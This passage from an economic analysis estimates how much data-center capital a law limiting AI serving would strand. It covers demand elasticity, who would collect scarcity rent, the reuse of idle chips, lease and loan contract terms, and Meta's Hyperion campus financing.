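| Serve permitted models | Closed above today's total | Closed above half of today's total | Open |
| Train models | Legal, with limited income to pay for it | Legal, with less income to pay for it | Legal, but pointless for models nobody may serve |
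| Scientific and ordinary cloud work | Open but small | Open but small | Open but small |
| Move the chips abroad | Closed only if the limit is international | Closed only if the limit is international | Rarely needed unless demand falls sharply |

Training is the most natural alternative use for idle serving chips, since it uses the same accelerators. How many it could absorb depends on how the chips are divided. Suppose half of a country's chips serve and half train. A law that halved serving would idle a quarter of all the chips, and training would have to grow by half to employ them. Developers would have to fund that growth while the law halved the volume they could sell. Under a freeze, a company with a better model could still charge more for each permitted token, but that benefit shrinks as more companies pursue it. Some serving chips would also be hard to reuse, because large training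 runs need thousands of chips on one fast network and companies often place serving equipment in smaller sites near users. Owners would lose this option altogether if the treaty that limited serving also limited training, as MIRI's draft would limit it.

Scientists could use some of the idle machines. But many simulations of weather, materials or nuclear reactions need 64-bit arithmetic, and chip designers have been sacrificing 64-bit performance to speed up AI work. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion at 16 bits. Its newer B300 reaches little more than 1 trillion at 64 bits. Researchers in biology and other fields that use AI methods would have less trouble with the hardware, but a regulator might count their work as serving.

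Research budgets are also far too small to preserve the chips' value. El Capitan, one of the most powerful US government supercomputers, cost about $600 million, and the GPU servers in a single 200-megawatt campus cost six times as much. Researchers would use a great deal of computing time if the price were low enough, but an owner who earns little more than the electricity bill has still lost most of the chips' value. Ordinary cloud customers mainly want general-purpose processors and storage, which account for about 10 percent of the campus's equipment cost.

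Moving the chips abroad could preserve more value if the limit were national and the owner found customers there. Placing them all could be difficult if the country were the United States, which held about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. If half of American accelerators were used for serving and the limit idled half of those, the displaced chips would equal 75 percent of the AI computing capacity installed in the rest of the world.

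Chips shipped abroad would need liquid-cooled buildings with large power supplies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new data center takes about 22 months to build in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest of the ten countries they studied. A chip with a six-year life would lose a third of its book value during two years in a warehouse. Export controls might also forbid the shipment. Loan terms are another barrier. Cape Fear Advisors found that the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The lenders would have to agree to a sale first, although they might do so quickly if the servers would otherwise sit idle.

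### What happened when governments restricted computing hardware

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower accelerator, for that market to comply with earlier export rules. The company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold chips and for parts it had promised to buy.

Nvidia had first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. It saved about $1 billion, partly by reusing materials in other products, which owners of finished servers could not easily do. In the following quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge, or 4 percent. So a chip designed for one market was hard to sell elsewhere after that market closed, even though it was new and legal nearly everywhere else. Ordinary accelerators have more potential buyers,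 so they should hold their value better under a limit in one country.

The $4.5 billion also leaves out the profit Nvidia would have made, which a measure of stranded value would include. The company said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s in the same quarter.

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining was closer to a serving limit, because it stopped owners from running machines they already had. Bitcoin miners earn coins by running calculations on chips that can do nothing else. Starting in May, authorities ordered mines to close, province by province. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing fell from 44 percent in May to zero in July. The network's total computing power roughly halved, then recovered by about the end of the year as owners moved machines to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan,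 and other miners installed new ones.

In the meantime, used machines flooded the market, and Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, suspended some sales to support prices. Miners outside China did very well because the Bitcoin network pays out a nearly fixed number of coins, so each machine still running earned a larger share while the others were in transit. A national AI cap could similarly benefit permitted owners by raising prices.

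AI hardware would still be harder to move than mining machines were. A mining machine is an air-cooled box about the size of a large toaster. It works alone, tolerates interruptions and can run in a shipping container beside a power plant, whereas an AI rack needs liquid cooling, a fast network and a specialist crew. Some miners also evaded the ban, and Cambridge later estimated that China was back to about a fifth of world mining by early 2022, much of it hidden. A 100-megawatt AI site would be harder to hide, though small clusters might go undetected.

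### Fibre that outlived its owners

Optimists about data centers often point to the fibre-optic cables that telephone and internet companies laid in the late 1990s. The companies built far more than customers needed, and many went bankrupt after 2000. One of them, Global Crossing, listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Singapore Technologies Telemedia then bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized company for $250 million, which valued all of its shares at about $407 million. In 2011 a competitor, Level 3, agreed to buy the business for about $3 billion including debt. The cables kept working throughout, but most of the later gain went to people who bought them cheaply.

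Fibre could sit unused until demand grew because the glass ages slowly. Engineers also found ways to send far more data through the same strand by replacing the lasers and receivers at each end. In an AI campus, the grid connection and building shell resemble the glass, while the accelerators, which make up nearly half the cost, are more like the lasers and receivers.

Owners of the unused fibre were also legally free to sell capacity as soon as anyone wanted it, and internet traffic grew quickly enough to fill much of it within a decade. A ten-year cap on AI serving would hold back similar growth in the use of AI data centers. When the cap ended, a new owner might still want the site and its power supply, but would almost certainly fill the racks with different chips.

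## How much capital would a limit strand?

A law that halved AI serving worldwide at the end of 2026 could cost the owners of existing data centers as much as $900 billion, or it could leave them richer. The range is wide because halving the supply would push up the price, and the design of the law would largely determine who collected the increase. A freeze would do much less damage to working sites, and its costs would fall mainly on sites that builders had started and could no longer fill. These figures are rough calculations from stated assumptions rather than forecasts.

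### The formula and its baseline

Written out year by year, for a data center whose equipment has n years left to run, the measure of stranded value is:

Stranded value = sum over years 1 to n of (E₀ − E₁) ÷ (1 + r)^t + (V₀ − V₁) ÷ (1 + r)^n

E is the site's net earnings in year t, and r is the yearly discount rate. V is what the land, building and grid connection are worth once the equipment has worn out. The subscript 0 marks the world without the limit and 1 the world with it.

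The baseline, E₀ and V₀, must already reflect losses that would have happened without the limit, from newer chips or a slump in demand. Such losses can be large. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that the companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November 2026. If a government had announced a cap that week, an investor who measured the damage from June's prices would have wrongly attributed that earlier fall to the cap.

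### Gartner's forecast of losses without a limit

In October 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) warned that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could face impairment by the end of 2030. A company records an impairment when it concludes that an asset cannot earn back its value in the accounts, and it writes down the difference.

Gartner compares the revenue owners need with the revenue they are likely to get. It forecasts $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending worldwide from 2025 through 2030, according to Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*. To cover announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return, owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030. Gartner expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion, a gap of $4.9 trillion. The impairment figure is smaller than the gap, presumably because many of the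 assets would still earn revenue after 2030.

The weakest part of the estimate is probably the share of AI revenue that reaches the owners. Gartner puts total revenue from AI software, services and consumer products at $4.4 trillion by 2030 and credits no more than 30 percent of revenue to infrastructure. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is $1.3 trillion, so the figures are consistent only if $4.4 trillion is the yearly figure for 2030 and the six-year total is about $12 trillion. Gartner's share is low because most AI developers own little infrastructure, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). But a developer without data centers has to rent them, and its rent is revenue for the owner. If half of the $12 trillion reached owners that way, they would get $6 trillion and the gap would shrink to $2.5 trillion.

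Gartner's $3.5 trillion is the loss it expects if owners keep spending at the present pace, so even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure what a limit would strand. About $6 trillion of the $7.5 trillion in spending is for 2027 through 2030. A freeze at the end of 2026 would stop much of that spending, so it might spare investors some of the write-downs Gartner predicts.

The baseline also differs between firms. Gartner expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, because customers will spend too little on rented AI computing for most providers to recover their costs before newer chips replace the current ones. If so, a limit would strand little capital at firms that were going to fail anyway. Other forecasts change quickly. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner raised its forecast of 2030 spending on data-center systems by 58 percent in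 a single quarterly update, to $2.16 trillion.

### What halving the supply would do to the price

The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises 1 percent. If ε is the same at every price, then:

New price ÷ old price = (new quantity ÷ old quantity)^(−1 ÷ ε)

Suppose a law halves AI serving. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price quadruples and revenue doubles. If the elasticity is 1, the price doubles and revenue stays the same. If it is 2, customers give up AI more readily, so the price rises only 41 percent and revenue falls 29 percent. Whether a cut hurts the industry as a whole therefore depends heavily on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

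Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated elasticities from usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many providers. They compared providers that offered the same open-weight model at different prices. Controlling only for the date gave an elasticity of 0.55, which they consider biased because better models cost more and attract more use. Controlling for the model gave 1.08, and controlling for the provider as well gave 1.11.

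These figures overstate how much total use would fall. A customer who leaves one provider for a cheaper one counts as lost demand in the data, but after a national cut every provider would be more expensive at once. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller, at least in the short run. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi also used OpenRouter data and found an elasticity of almost exactly one.

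A sale in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes how OpenAI cut the price of its Terra model by 60 percent and of its Luna model by 90 percent for most of a 19-day period. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, which implies elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. However, about three quarters of the share the two models gained came from other companies' models. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the sale began, so some of the growth would have happened at full price.

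For its Economic Index report, Anthropic sampled a million exchanges from August 2025 between its model Claude and business customers' software, and compared how often customers used Claude for cheap and expensive tasks. After adjusting for the type of task, it found that a 1 percent higher cost went with 0.29 percent less use. Anthropic calls the result preliminary. The study compares different tasks at one time and does not follow customers through a price rise.

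| Evidence | Elasticity | Price if serving halves | Revenue if serving halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cost of different tasks | 0.29 | 10.9 times | 5.5 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, providers of the same model | 1.08–1.11 | 1.9 times | down 5–7% |
| OpenRouter, Luna discount | about 1.1 | 1.8 times | down 8% |
| OpenRouter, Terra discount | about 1.9 | 1.4 times | down 28% |

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, concludes that demand is inelastic overall, although hobbyists quickly switch to cheaper models. Two theoretical papers reach the opposite conclusion. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that demand for inference will be elastic because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds an elasticity above one in a simulation where the price halves, but a simulation's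 results mostly reflect the customer behavior its designers assumed.

Over the first few months of a cut, the price elasticity of demand across the whole market is probably below one, so customers would spend more in total on half as much AI. That conclusion is much less certain for later years, when businesses could redesign their products to use fewer tokens. It also rests largely on data from one marketplace, OpenRouter, which Nagle and Yue (2025) put at just under 1 percent of the market for language-model serving.

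The elevenfold price rise in the table should not be taken literally. Well before prices reached that level, customers would run small models on their own computers, buy from abroad if the law allowed it, or hire people. Estimates based on modest price differences cannot show the price at which those alternatives become attractive.

### Who would collect the higher price

Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on serving, of which $6 billion goes to data-center owners as rent for chips and $4 billion to model developers. A law then halves serving. With an elasticity of 1, customers still spend $10 billion. At the old prices, the permitted half would have cost $5 billion. The other $5 billion is scarcity rent, the extra profit that exists only because the law made serving scarce.

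If the law attached permits to data centers, developers would have to bid for space in permitted sites, and the owners of those sites could collect most of the $5 billion. If it gave the permits to developers, half of the country's serving chips would be idle, and their owners would compete for the few customers allowed to use them. The rent on all serving chips, including those still in use, might fall until it barely covered running costs. Developers would then collect the scarcity rent and keep part of the $3 billion they would otherwise have paid for the permitted half of the chips. Existing contracts that fix the rent would delay this.

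A government could also give tradable permits to any company that had served AI in the past. The company would collect the scarcity rent even if it no longer ran any data centers. The government could instead keep the rent by auctioning permits or taxing tokens. *Position* (2026) argues for token taxes to offset unemployment and inequality caused by AI, and suggests charging them only once AI has begun to transform economic growth. If the tax took all of the scarcity rent, owners would receive the old price on half the volume. If companies kept their old prices and rationed access, the rent would go to the customers who got access.

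Where the law leaves the matter to bargaining, developers of the best models seem better placed than chip owners. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that sellers of two open-weight Llama models charged less than twice what they paid to rent the chips, so more than half of the price covered chips. Any company can offer an open model, and competition keeps the markup low. Demirer and colleagues found open models to be about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. A developer with a closed model that customers particularly want can choose among many similar data centers, but the data centers cannot easily find another such developer.

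### A 200-megawatt campus two years after opening

Van Nieuwerburgh describes an $8.2 billion campus that can be used to quantify these cases. He designed the example around training, but suppose the campus opened two years before the law and its owner uses it only for serving.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Computing equipment, mostly chips | cost $5.6bn, 5-year life |
| Building and power works | cost $2.6bn, 20-year life |
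| Revenue at full load | $2.5bn a year |
| Running costs at full load | $0.5bn a year, of which $0.2bn varies with use |
| Equipment at age five | worth nothing |
| Building and power works at that time | worth $1.95bn, their book value |
| Discount rate | 12%, Gartner's required return |
| Duration of the limit | longer than the equipment's remaining three years |

After two years, the equipment has a book value of $3.4 billion and the building and power works $2.3 billion, for a total of $5.7 billion. The revenue figure of $2.5 billion a year is cautious. The $3.9 billion for GPU servers would buy about 126,000 H100s at $31,000 each, which would rent for $3.4 billion a year at late November 2026 rates. The lower figure allows for chips earning less as they age and some standing idle between customers. At that revenue, the project returns about 12.5 percent a year on its original cost.

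Without a limit, three more years of net earnings at $2 billion a year are worth $4.8 billion today. The site's later value adds $1.4 billion, so the campus is worth $6.2 billion, or half a billion more than its book value.

Under the cut, we assume that every campus may run half its chips and that its site will sell for half as much at the end, because half the country's data center halls will be surplus. Where owners collect the scarcity rent, we also assume that their revenue changes in proportion to customers' total spending.

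| Case | Net earnings per year | Value of campus | Stranded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $2.0bn | $6.2bn | – |
| Freeze, chip rents unchanged | $2.0bn | $6.2bn | none |
| Freeze, chip rents double | $4.5bn | $12.2bn | gain of $6.0bn |
| Cut, developers hold the permits and chip rents collapse | none | $0.7bn | $5.5bn |
| Cut, government takes the scarcity rent | $0.85bn | $2.7bn | $3.5bn |
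| Cut, owner collects, elasticity 2 | $1.4bn | $4.0bn | $2.2bn |
| Cut, owner collects, elasticity 1 | $2.1bn | $5.7bn | $0.5bn |
| Cut, owner collects, elasticity 0.5 | $4.6bn | $11.7bn | gain of $5.6bn |
| Model ban, strong demand | $2.0bn | $6.2bn | none |
| Model ban, revenue 15% lower | $1.6bn | $5.3bn | $0.9bn |

This campus was already running at full load, so the freeze doesn't force it to cut back. Its chip rents would double if, for example, supply would otherwise have doubled and the elasticity was 1. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly argues that shortages of power and chips could raise the value of existing sites by limiting future competition. An owner would get this gain only with a secure permit to keep running.

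The cut's effect on the campus owner depends more on who collects the scarcity rent than on the lost volume. With an elasticity of 1, the cut strands $0.5 billion if the owner collects the rent and $5.5 billion if developers hold the permits. Most of the difference is a transfer between companies. Customers are worse off either way because they pay as much as before for half the service, but stranded value does not include their loss.

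Rationing by site would produce larger gains and losses than running every campus at half load. Suppose prices double and the regulator lets one of two identical campuses run in full but closes the other. The first gains $6.0 billion. If the second can sell only its power works, for about $0.4 billion, it loses $5.8 billion. Together they gain about $0.2 billion, whereas two campuses at half load would lose $0.9 billion between them, partly because both would still pay for staff, maintenance and insurance. If owners could trade permits, they would probably fill some sites and close others.

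The capital that a model ban would strand is harder to calculate, because usage and spending lead to different estimates of how much the best models matter. Demirer and colleagues ranked the tokens sold on OpenRouter in December 2025 by the intelligence of the model that produced them. The token at the 90th percentile came from a model that scored about 0.6 on their index, while the best available model scored above 0.7. A ban on only the very best models would therefore have affected few tokens. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers moved to it almost one for one from its predecessor. If they moved back as easily after a ban, the chips would stay in use.

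Spending is more concentrated in expensive models than token use is. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80 percent of tokens at an average of six times the price of open ones, which works out to about 96 percent of spending. A ban on the most capable models would affect far less than this, because not every closed model is among them, but it could still take a much larger share of revenue than of tokens. The developer of the banned model would lose most of that revenue, and the campus would lose only the difference between what the developer paid for its chips and what the developer's successor bid.

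The results also change if the baseline includes competition from newer chips. If that competition would have reduced the campus's revenue by a fifth in the second year and another fifth in the third, the campus was worth $5.2 billion before the law rather than $6.2 billion. The cut with a government auction would then strand $2.9 billion instead of $3.5 billion.

The loss also shrinks as the campus ages. In the same auction case, with steady revenue, the cut strands $4.7 billion if the law takes effect the day the campus opens, $3.5 billion after two years, $1.9 billion after four and about $1.0 billion after five, when the equipment is already worthless and only the site can lose value.

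### From one campus to the industry

Gartner's forecasts imply worldwide AI capital spending of about $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026. Suppose owners divided this money between equipment and buildings in the same proportions as on the 200-megawatt campus, and every site earns the same return. At the end of 2026, spending from 2025 would be about 18 months old on average, and spending from 2026 about six months old. The remaining book value would be $1.3 trillion, including $0.85 trillion of computing equipment. The total excludes everything owners bought before 2025.

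The share of this capital that serves users is the largest unknown after the price response. Gartner (2025) forecast that inference would make up 55 percent of spending on AI-optimized cloud infrastructure in 2026. That market was worth only $37.5 billion and excluded the machines that large companies use themselves. The ranges below therefore assume a serving share of 30 to 70 percent.

| Limit enacted at the end of 2026 | Stranded value of existing sites worldwide |
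|---|---|
| Freeze | none, or a gain |
| Cut, developers hold the permits and chip rents collapse | $380–880bn |
| Cut, government takes the scarcity rent | $230–540bn |
| Cut, owners collect, elasticity 2 | $140–330bn |
| Cut, owners collect, elasticity 1 | $15–40bn |
| Cut, owners collect, elasticity 0.5 | gain of $410–960bn |
| Model ban | none to $150bn |

These ranges assume a worldwide limit, so they don't account for chips that owners could move to another country. They also assume that the market would have stayed the same size without the limit. If demand would have kept growing, permitted serving would become scarcer each year, and permit holders would earn more than the table shows.

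A freeze would bind as soon as the next data center was ready to open. Amazon's chief executive said in July 2026 that even $220 billion of spending that year would not meet demand, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*. Companies that had built or ordered capacity for that demand would bear the loss, while those already serving it would keep their income.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts US data centers under construction at 36 gigawatts, the equivalent of 180 campuses of 200 megawatts. Finishing them all as AI sites would cost about $1.5 trillion. Suppose that each campus is halfway through its building and power works. Because builders install chips last, its owner has spent $1.3 billion and still has $6.9 billion to pay. The finished campus would have been worth $8.3 billion on opening day, so the right to continue was worth about $1.4 billion, which is the stranded value if the owner abandons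 the campus and recovers nothing. For 180 campuses, with 30 to 70 percent of the capacity meant for serving, the total is $75–180 billion, before any cancellation fees. Some of the 36 gigawatts is for ordinary computing, which would lower the total. A cut would also strand these unfinished sites, adding to the amounts in the table.

If a limit stops a project before construction starts, the owner loses far less than the project's announced cost. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US capacity could grow by as much as 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032, at a cost of $8.2 trillion. If a campus would cost $8.2 billion to build and be worth $8.3 billion on opening, its owner loses only about $0.1 billion if it is never started. For 1,000 such campuses, the loss is roughly $120 billion, and less in present value because most would open years from now. An owner who expected much higher returns would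 report a much larger loss, but the main support for that figure would be the owner's own forecast.

The loss from a cut would shrink each year as chips retired, if owners stopped buying more than they were allowed to run. At a serving share of 55 percent, a cut at the end of 2026 with a government auction would strand about $420 billion. Four years later, the potential loss on the same equipment and sites would be only about $130 billion, about three quarters of it in buildings and power works.

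Waiting would raise the total, however, because owners are still buying and their new purchases would outweigh retirements. Suppose spending climbs from $1.2 trillion in 2027 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, which matches Gartner's $6 trillion for the four years. A cut enacted at the end of 2028 would strand between $550 billion and $1.3 trillion, more than twice what the same cut would strand two years earlier.

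Retiring old chips would also shift some of the loss from chips to buildings. New accelerators do more work per unit of electricity, so under a lasting freeze each replacement would leave part of a site's power supply unused. If the campus needed only half its halls after its first chips retired, the loss would have a present value of about $0.7 billion. A freeze that seems harmless at first could therefore empty buildings five or ten years later, even if the limit were measured in operations rather than tokens.

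### Comparison with stranded oil and gas

Economists have estimated stranded fossil-fuel assets with much the same formula as the one used for the campus, counting future earnings and ignoring what the owners originally paid. Semieniuk and co-authors compared the profits that oil and gas producers could expect before and after investors revised their expectations about climate policy, in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022). The present value of the lost profits across 43,439 production assets was more than $1 trillion.

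Climate policy and cheaper alternatives reduce demand for oil, so its price falls and producers earn less even on the barrels they still sell. A serving limit instead restricts supply while demand stays strong, so the price of AI serving rises, much as oil-exporting countries have agreed on production quotas to earn more. Applying the oil method to AI without changing the price assumption would therefore show a large loss in cases where permitted owners gain.

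The market decides which oil fields close, because those with the highest costs become unprofitable first. Under a serving limit, the regulator may decide which data centers run, and an efficient new campus could sit idle while an older one with a permit keeps operating. Oil left in the ground can still be sold if the policy changes, but a chip that sits idle for a year loses a fifth of its five-year life. Losses on AI equipment would therefore start sooner than losses on oil fields and end much sooner.

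The choice of baseline is the biggest problem in applying the method to AI instead of oil. Semieniuk and co-authors start from what investors believed, so their total includes value that existed only because investors expected weak climate policy. That suits a study of how markets would react to news. A government that measured a serving limit this way would assume that, without the limit, AI demand would match the owners' forecast. On Gartner's numbers, that forecast is $4.9 trillion too high by 2030, so the government would wrongly attribute the shortfall to the limit.

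## Who must keep paying when the law forbids the serving?

A law against serving AI would rarely release tenants from paying rent on the machines, because paying would still be legal and lenders have insisted on contracts that give tenants few ways to stop. In the first few years, the AI developers and technology companies that had promised to pay for capacity would therefore bear most of the loss. Lenders would also lose money if a tenant went bankrupt, a lease expired before the loan did, or a court found that the law had ended the contract.

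### From the user to the lender

Money passes from users to a data center's lenders through a series of contracts, which get longer and stricter along the way. The lengths in the table are rough.

| Contract | Who pays whom | Usual length | If the law stops some of the serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription or usage fee | User pays developer | A month, or per token | Payment falls with use |
| Cloud capacity, take-or-pay | Developer pays cloud company | 2–6 years | Payment continues if the machines are available |
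| Chip lease | Developer or cloud company pays chip owner | 4–6 years | Payment continues in almost all circumstances |
| Data-center lease | Cloud company pays landlord | 4–20 years | Payment continues unless the lease contains an exit |
| Loan or bond | Landlord pays lender | Up to about 25 years | Payment continues |

The companies in the middle would lose income at once but still owe most of their bills. If the $8.2 billion campus has been open for two years, for example, a developer might have rented all its chips on a take-or-pay contract for the equipment's remaining three years. A cut then gives the permits to developers, and the market rent for chips collapses. Without the contract, the owner would lose $5.5 billion. With it, the developer must keep paying the old price and so bears $4.8 billion of that loss, while the owner bears the other $0.7 billion, which is the fall in the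 site's value.

If the law instead attached permits to data centers and this campus got none, the loss might shift back to the owner. A take-or-pay customer pays for machines that are ready to use, and the owner could no longer offer machines that can legally serve AI models. The owner would probably argue that the machines can still train models, so the outcome would depend on how the contract defines the service.

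### The exits that contracts allow

Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on two of the largest US data-center bond issues, describes the lease terms lenders accept in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026). The tenant should not be able to leave just because it wants to. Any right to terminate early should apply only to part of the site, and only after serious failures by the landlord or prolonged force majeure. A tenant that does terminate early should also pay a fee based on the outstanding debt.

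A force majeure clause lists events outside the parties' control that excuse a party from its obligations, though many such clauses do not excuse the payment of money. New York's highest court held in 1987 that a clause will ordinarily excuse only an event it names, so a tenant would want its clause to list government orders. If it does, a serving cap that lasted for years could count as prolonged force majeure, and lenders should worry about this way out of the lease more than any other.

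A generous force majeure clause can reduce rent without ending the lease. When Illinois closed restaurant dining rooms in 2020 because of Covid-19, Hitz Restaurant Group stopped paying rent on its premises in Chicago. Its lease excused either side if government orders hindered performance, but also stated that "Lack of money shall not be grounds for Force Majeure." The bankruptcy judge decided that the order, not a lack of money, had kept Hitz from paying. Hitz could still cook takeaway meals in about a quarter of the space, so it owed about a quarter of the rent. An AI company with the same clause might ask to pay half its rent if the law halved its serving.

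Landlords who need to borrow try to prevent this. For power cuts, Clifford Chance recommends that any rent reduction be proportional and capped, and that it give the tenant no right to leave. Under a stricter version, the tenant pays the full rent, the landlord then pays its lenders, and the tenant gets its reduction out of whatever remains. A lease that treated a serving limit this way would make the landlord's shareholders bear the reduction before its lenders did.

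A change-in-law clause deals with new legislation directly. It may let a supplier pass on extra costs, require both sides to renegotiate, or let either side end the contract if the service becomes unlawful. A clause that only shares extra costs would not help a developer much, because a serving limit takes away its customers without making the machines more expensive to run.

Equipment leases often go further, with a hell-or-high-water clause that requires payment in all circumstances. In most US states, the commercial code implies this clause in a business finance lease, where a financier buys equipment the user has chosen and leases it to the user. Once the user accepts the equipment, it must keep paying no matter what happens to its business.

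Borrowers have even fewer ways to stop paying than tenants. The usual illegality clause in a loan protects the lender, who can demand early repayment if it becomes unlawful to keep lending. Construction lenders can also withhold the next instalment if the borrower no longer meets the loan's conditions. A serving limit could therefore cut off the money for a half-built campus while the owner still owed everything it had already borrowed.

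### A ban and a cap that only makes serving unprofitable

If the contract doesn't cover the event, a company has to rely on general contract law. Illegality excuses a party if performing its own promise has become illegal. Suppose a developer has promised a bank two years' access to a model, and a ban then forces the developer to withdraw it. The developer no longer has to supply the model, and the bank no longer has to pay for it. But the developer must still pay for its chips, since no law forbids that payment.

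The developer's better argument is frustration of purpose, a doctrine that can release a party when an event that neither side expected destroys nearly all the value of what it was to receive. A wartime case from California, *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), comes close to the AI problem. In August 1941 a dealer leased a site in Beverly Hills to sell new cars. The following January the US government halted ordinary sales of new cars, then allowed some to buyers with priority, and the dealer moved out. The state's supreme court held that the dealer still owed the rent. The order had restricted the business without destroying it, the landlord had agreed to let the dealer use the site for other purposes, and anyone in the trade could have foreseen wartime controls by August 1941.

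The same year, another California court released a drive-in restaurant from its lease of neon signs in *20th Century Lites v. Goodman*. A blackout order forbade the restaurant to light the signs at night, and they had no other use.

Accelerators under a freeze or a cut are more like the car showroom, because their user may still serve the permitted amount and train models with the remaining capacity. A complete ban on serving would make them more like the neon signs, but only if the contract allowed no other use. During Prohibition, courts were likewise more willing to release tenants whose leases allowed only a saloon than tenants who could open another business on the premises.

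A company has almost no argument for being excused from its payments if a cap leaves serving legal but unprofitable. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year from chips it rents for $2.5 billion, and the government begins to auction serving permits. If the permit costs $1 billion a year, the developer's $500 million profit becomes a $500 million loss. But it can still do everything it promised, and courts do not excuse a party merely because a new law has made a bargain expensive.

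English courts are also strict. The European Medicines Agency, an EU body, had to leave London because of Brexit and argued that this had frustrated its office lease, which ran until 2039. The High Court rejected the argument in 2019, partly because the agency could still sublet the offices.

The argument is weaker for newer contracts because their signers could more easily have foreseen a serving limit. Draft treaties that restrict AI computing have been public since at least 2025, and companies already warn their shareholders about new AI regulation. A company that signed a 15-year lease in late 2026 without mentioning a serving limit would struggle to persuade a judge that the limit was unforeseeable.

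### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is a data-center campus of about 2,060 megawatts that Meta is building in Louisiana and expects to open in 2029. In October 2025 Meta sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and kept 20 percent. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion at 6.58 percent against assets worth $30.4 billion, or about 90 percent of their value. The bonds mature in 2049.

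This debt pays for buildings, power and cooling, while Meta pays for the chips separately. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the computing equipment for a 200-megawatt campus at $5.6 billion. At that rate, equipping Hyperion would cost about $58 billion, so Meta could lose far more on the equipment than on the lease.

The tenant is Pelican Leap, a Meta subsidiary with a separate lease on each of 11 data centers, according to the finance consultant Kothari in *Meta-morphed*. Each lease lasts four years, and Pelican Leap can renew it for up to 20 years in total. Meta itself guarantees the rent, according to Miller (2026) in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, a filing by a lawyer for two groups that want Louisiana's utility regulator to re-examine the project. The guarantee matters because US bankruptcy law caps a landlord's claim for future rent against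 an insolvent tenant at one to three years' worth.

A serving limit enacted at the end of 2026 would come more than two years before the first rent is due. Meta would still have to finish the campus, since it bears the risk of delays and cost overruns. It would then owe $12.31 billion for the first four years and could not leave before 2033.

Schmedders puts the cash available for debt payments at $1.12 for every dollar due, so a fall of about 11 percent would leave just enough to make them. The rent doesn't depend on how much Meta serves, so serving less would not cause that fall, but leaving buildings could. If the rent were equal across the 11 buildings and Meta left one, the remaining cash would cover the existing debt payments 1.02 times. If it left two, coverage would drop to 0.92 times.

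### What the residual value guarantee covers

Lenders accepted four-year leases on Hyperion, a campus financed with 24-year bonds, because Meta added a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed floor when Meta leaves. Moody's explains in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that a company owes money under such a guarantee only if the lease ends and the property is worth less than the floor. If a serving limit made Hyperion almost worthless but Meta kept renewing, it would owe only rent.

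Meta caps its guarantee at about $28 billion in total, a limit that falls over time, and measures any shortfall separately for each property. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, up to the last renewal date in 2045. If Meta renewed then, its rent would cover the final four years of the bonds.

The floor for 2033 is not public, so this example assumes it is $25 billion. Beignet will owe about $24 billion that year if it repays the bonds in equal yearly amounts over 20 years from 2029. The table also assumes that Meta leaves all 11 buildings, and that the campus would sell for $30 billion without a limit and $15 billion under a cut. The worst case assumes that a buyer would pay only for the power works, at the same benchmark price as before.

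| Situation in 2033 | Sale price | Meta pays | Bondholders get, with guarantee | Bondholders get, without guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $30bn | nothing | $24bn | $24bn |
| Cut | $15bn | $10bn | $24bn | $15bn |
| Only the power works have buyers | $4bn | $21bn | $24bn | $4bn |

The guarantee fully protects the bondholders from a cut that would otherwise cost them $9 billion, or 38 percent of what Beignet owes them. Meta can probably afford to pay, since $10 billion is a little over two weeks of its revenue. It took in $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 98 percent of it from advertising. A limit that also counted the AI models behind its advertising would put more of that income at risk.

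The rating agency S&P left the guarantee out when it calculated Meta's debt. According to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), S&P did not expect Meta to pay because it saw "significant headroom" between the floor and an independent appraisal of the campus. A nationwide cut in AI serving would lower every bidder's price, and in the example it turns $5 billion of headroom into a $10 billion shortfall.

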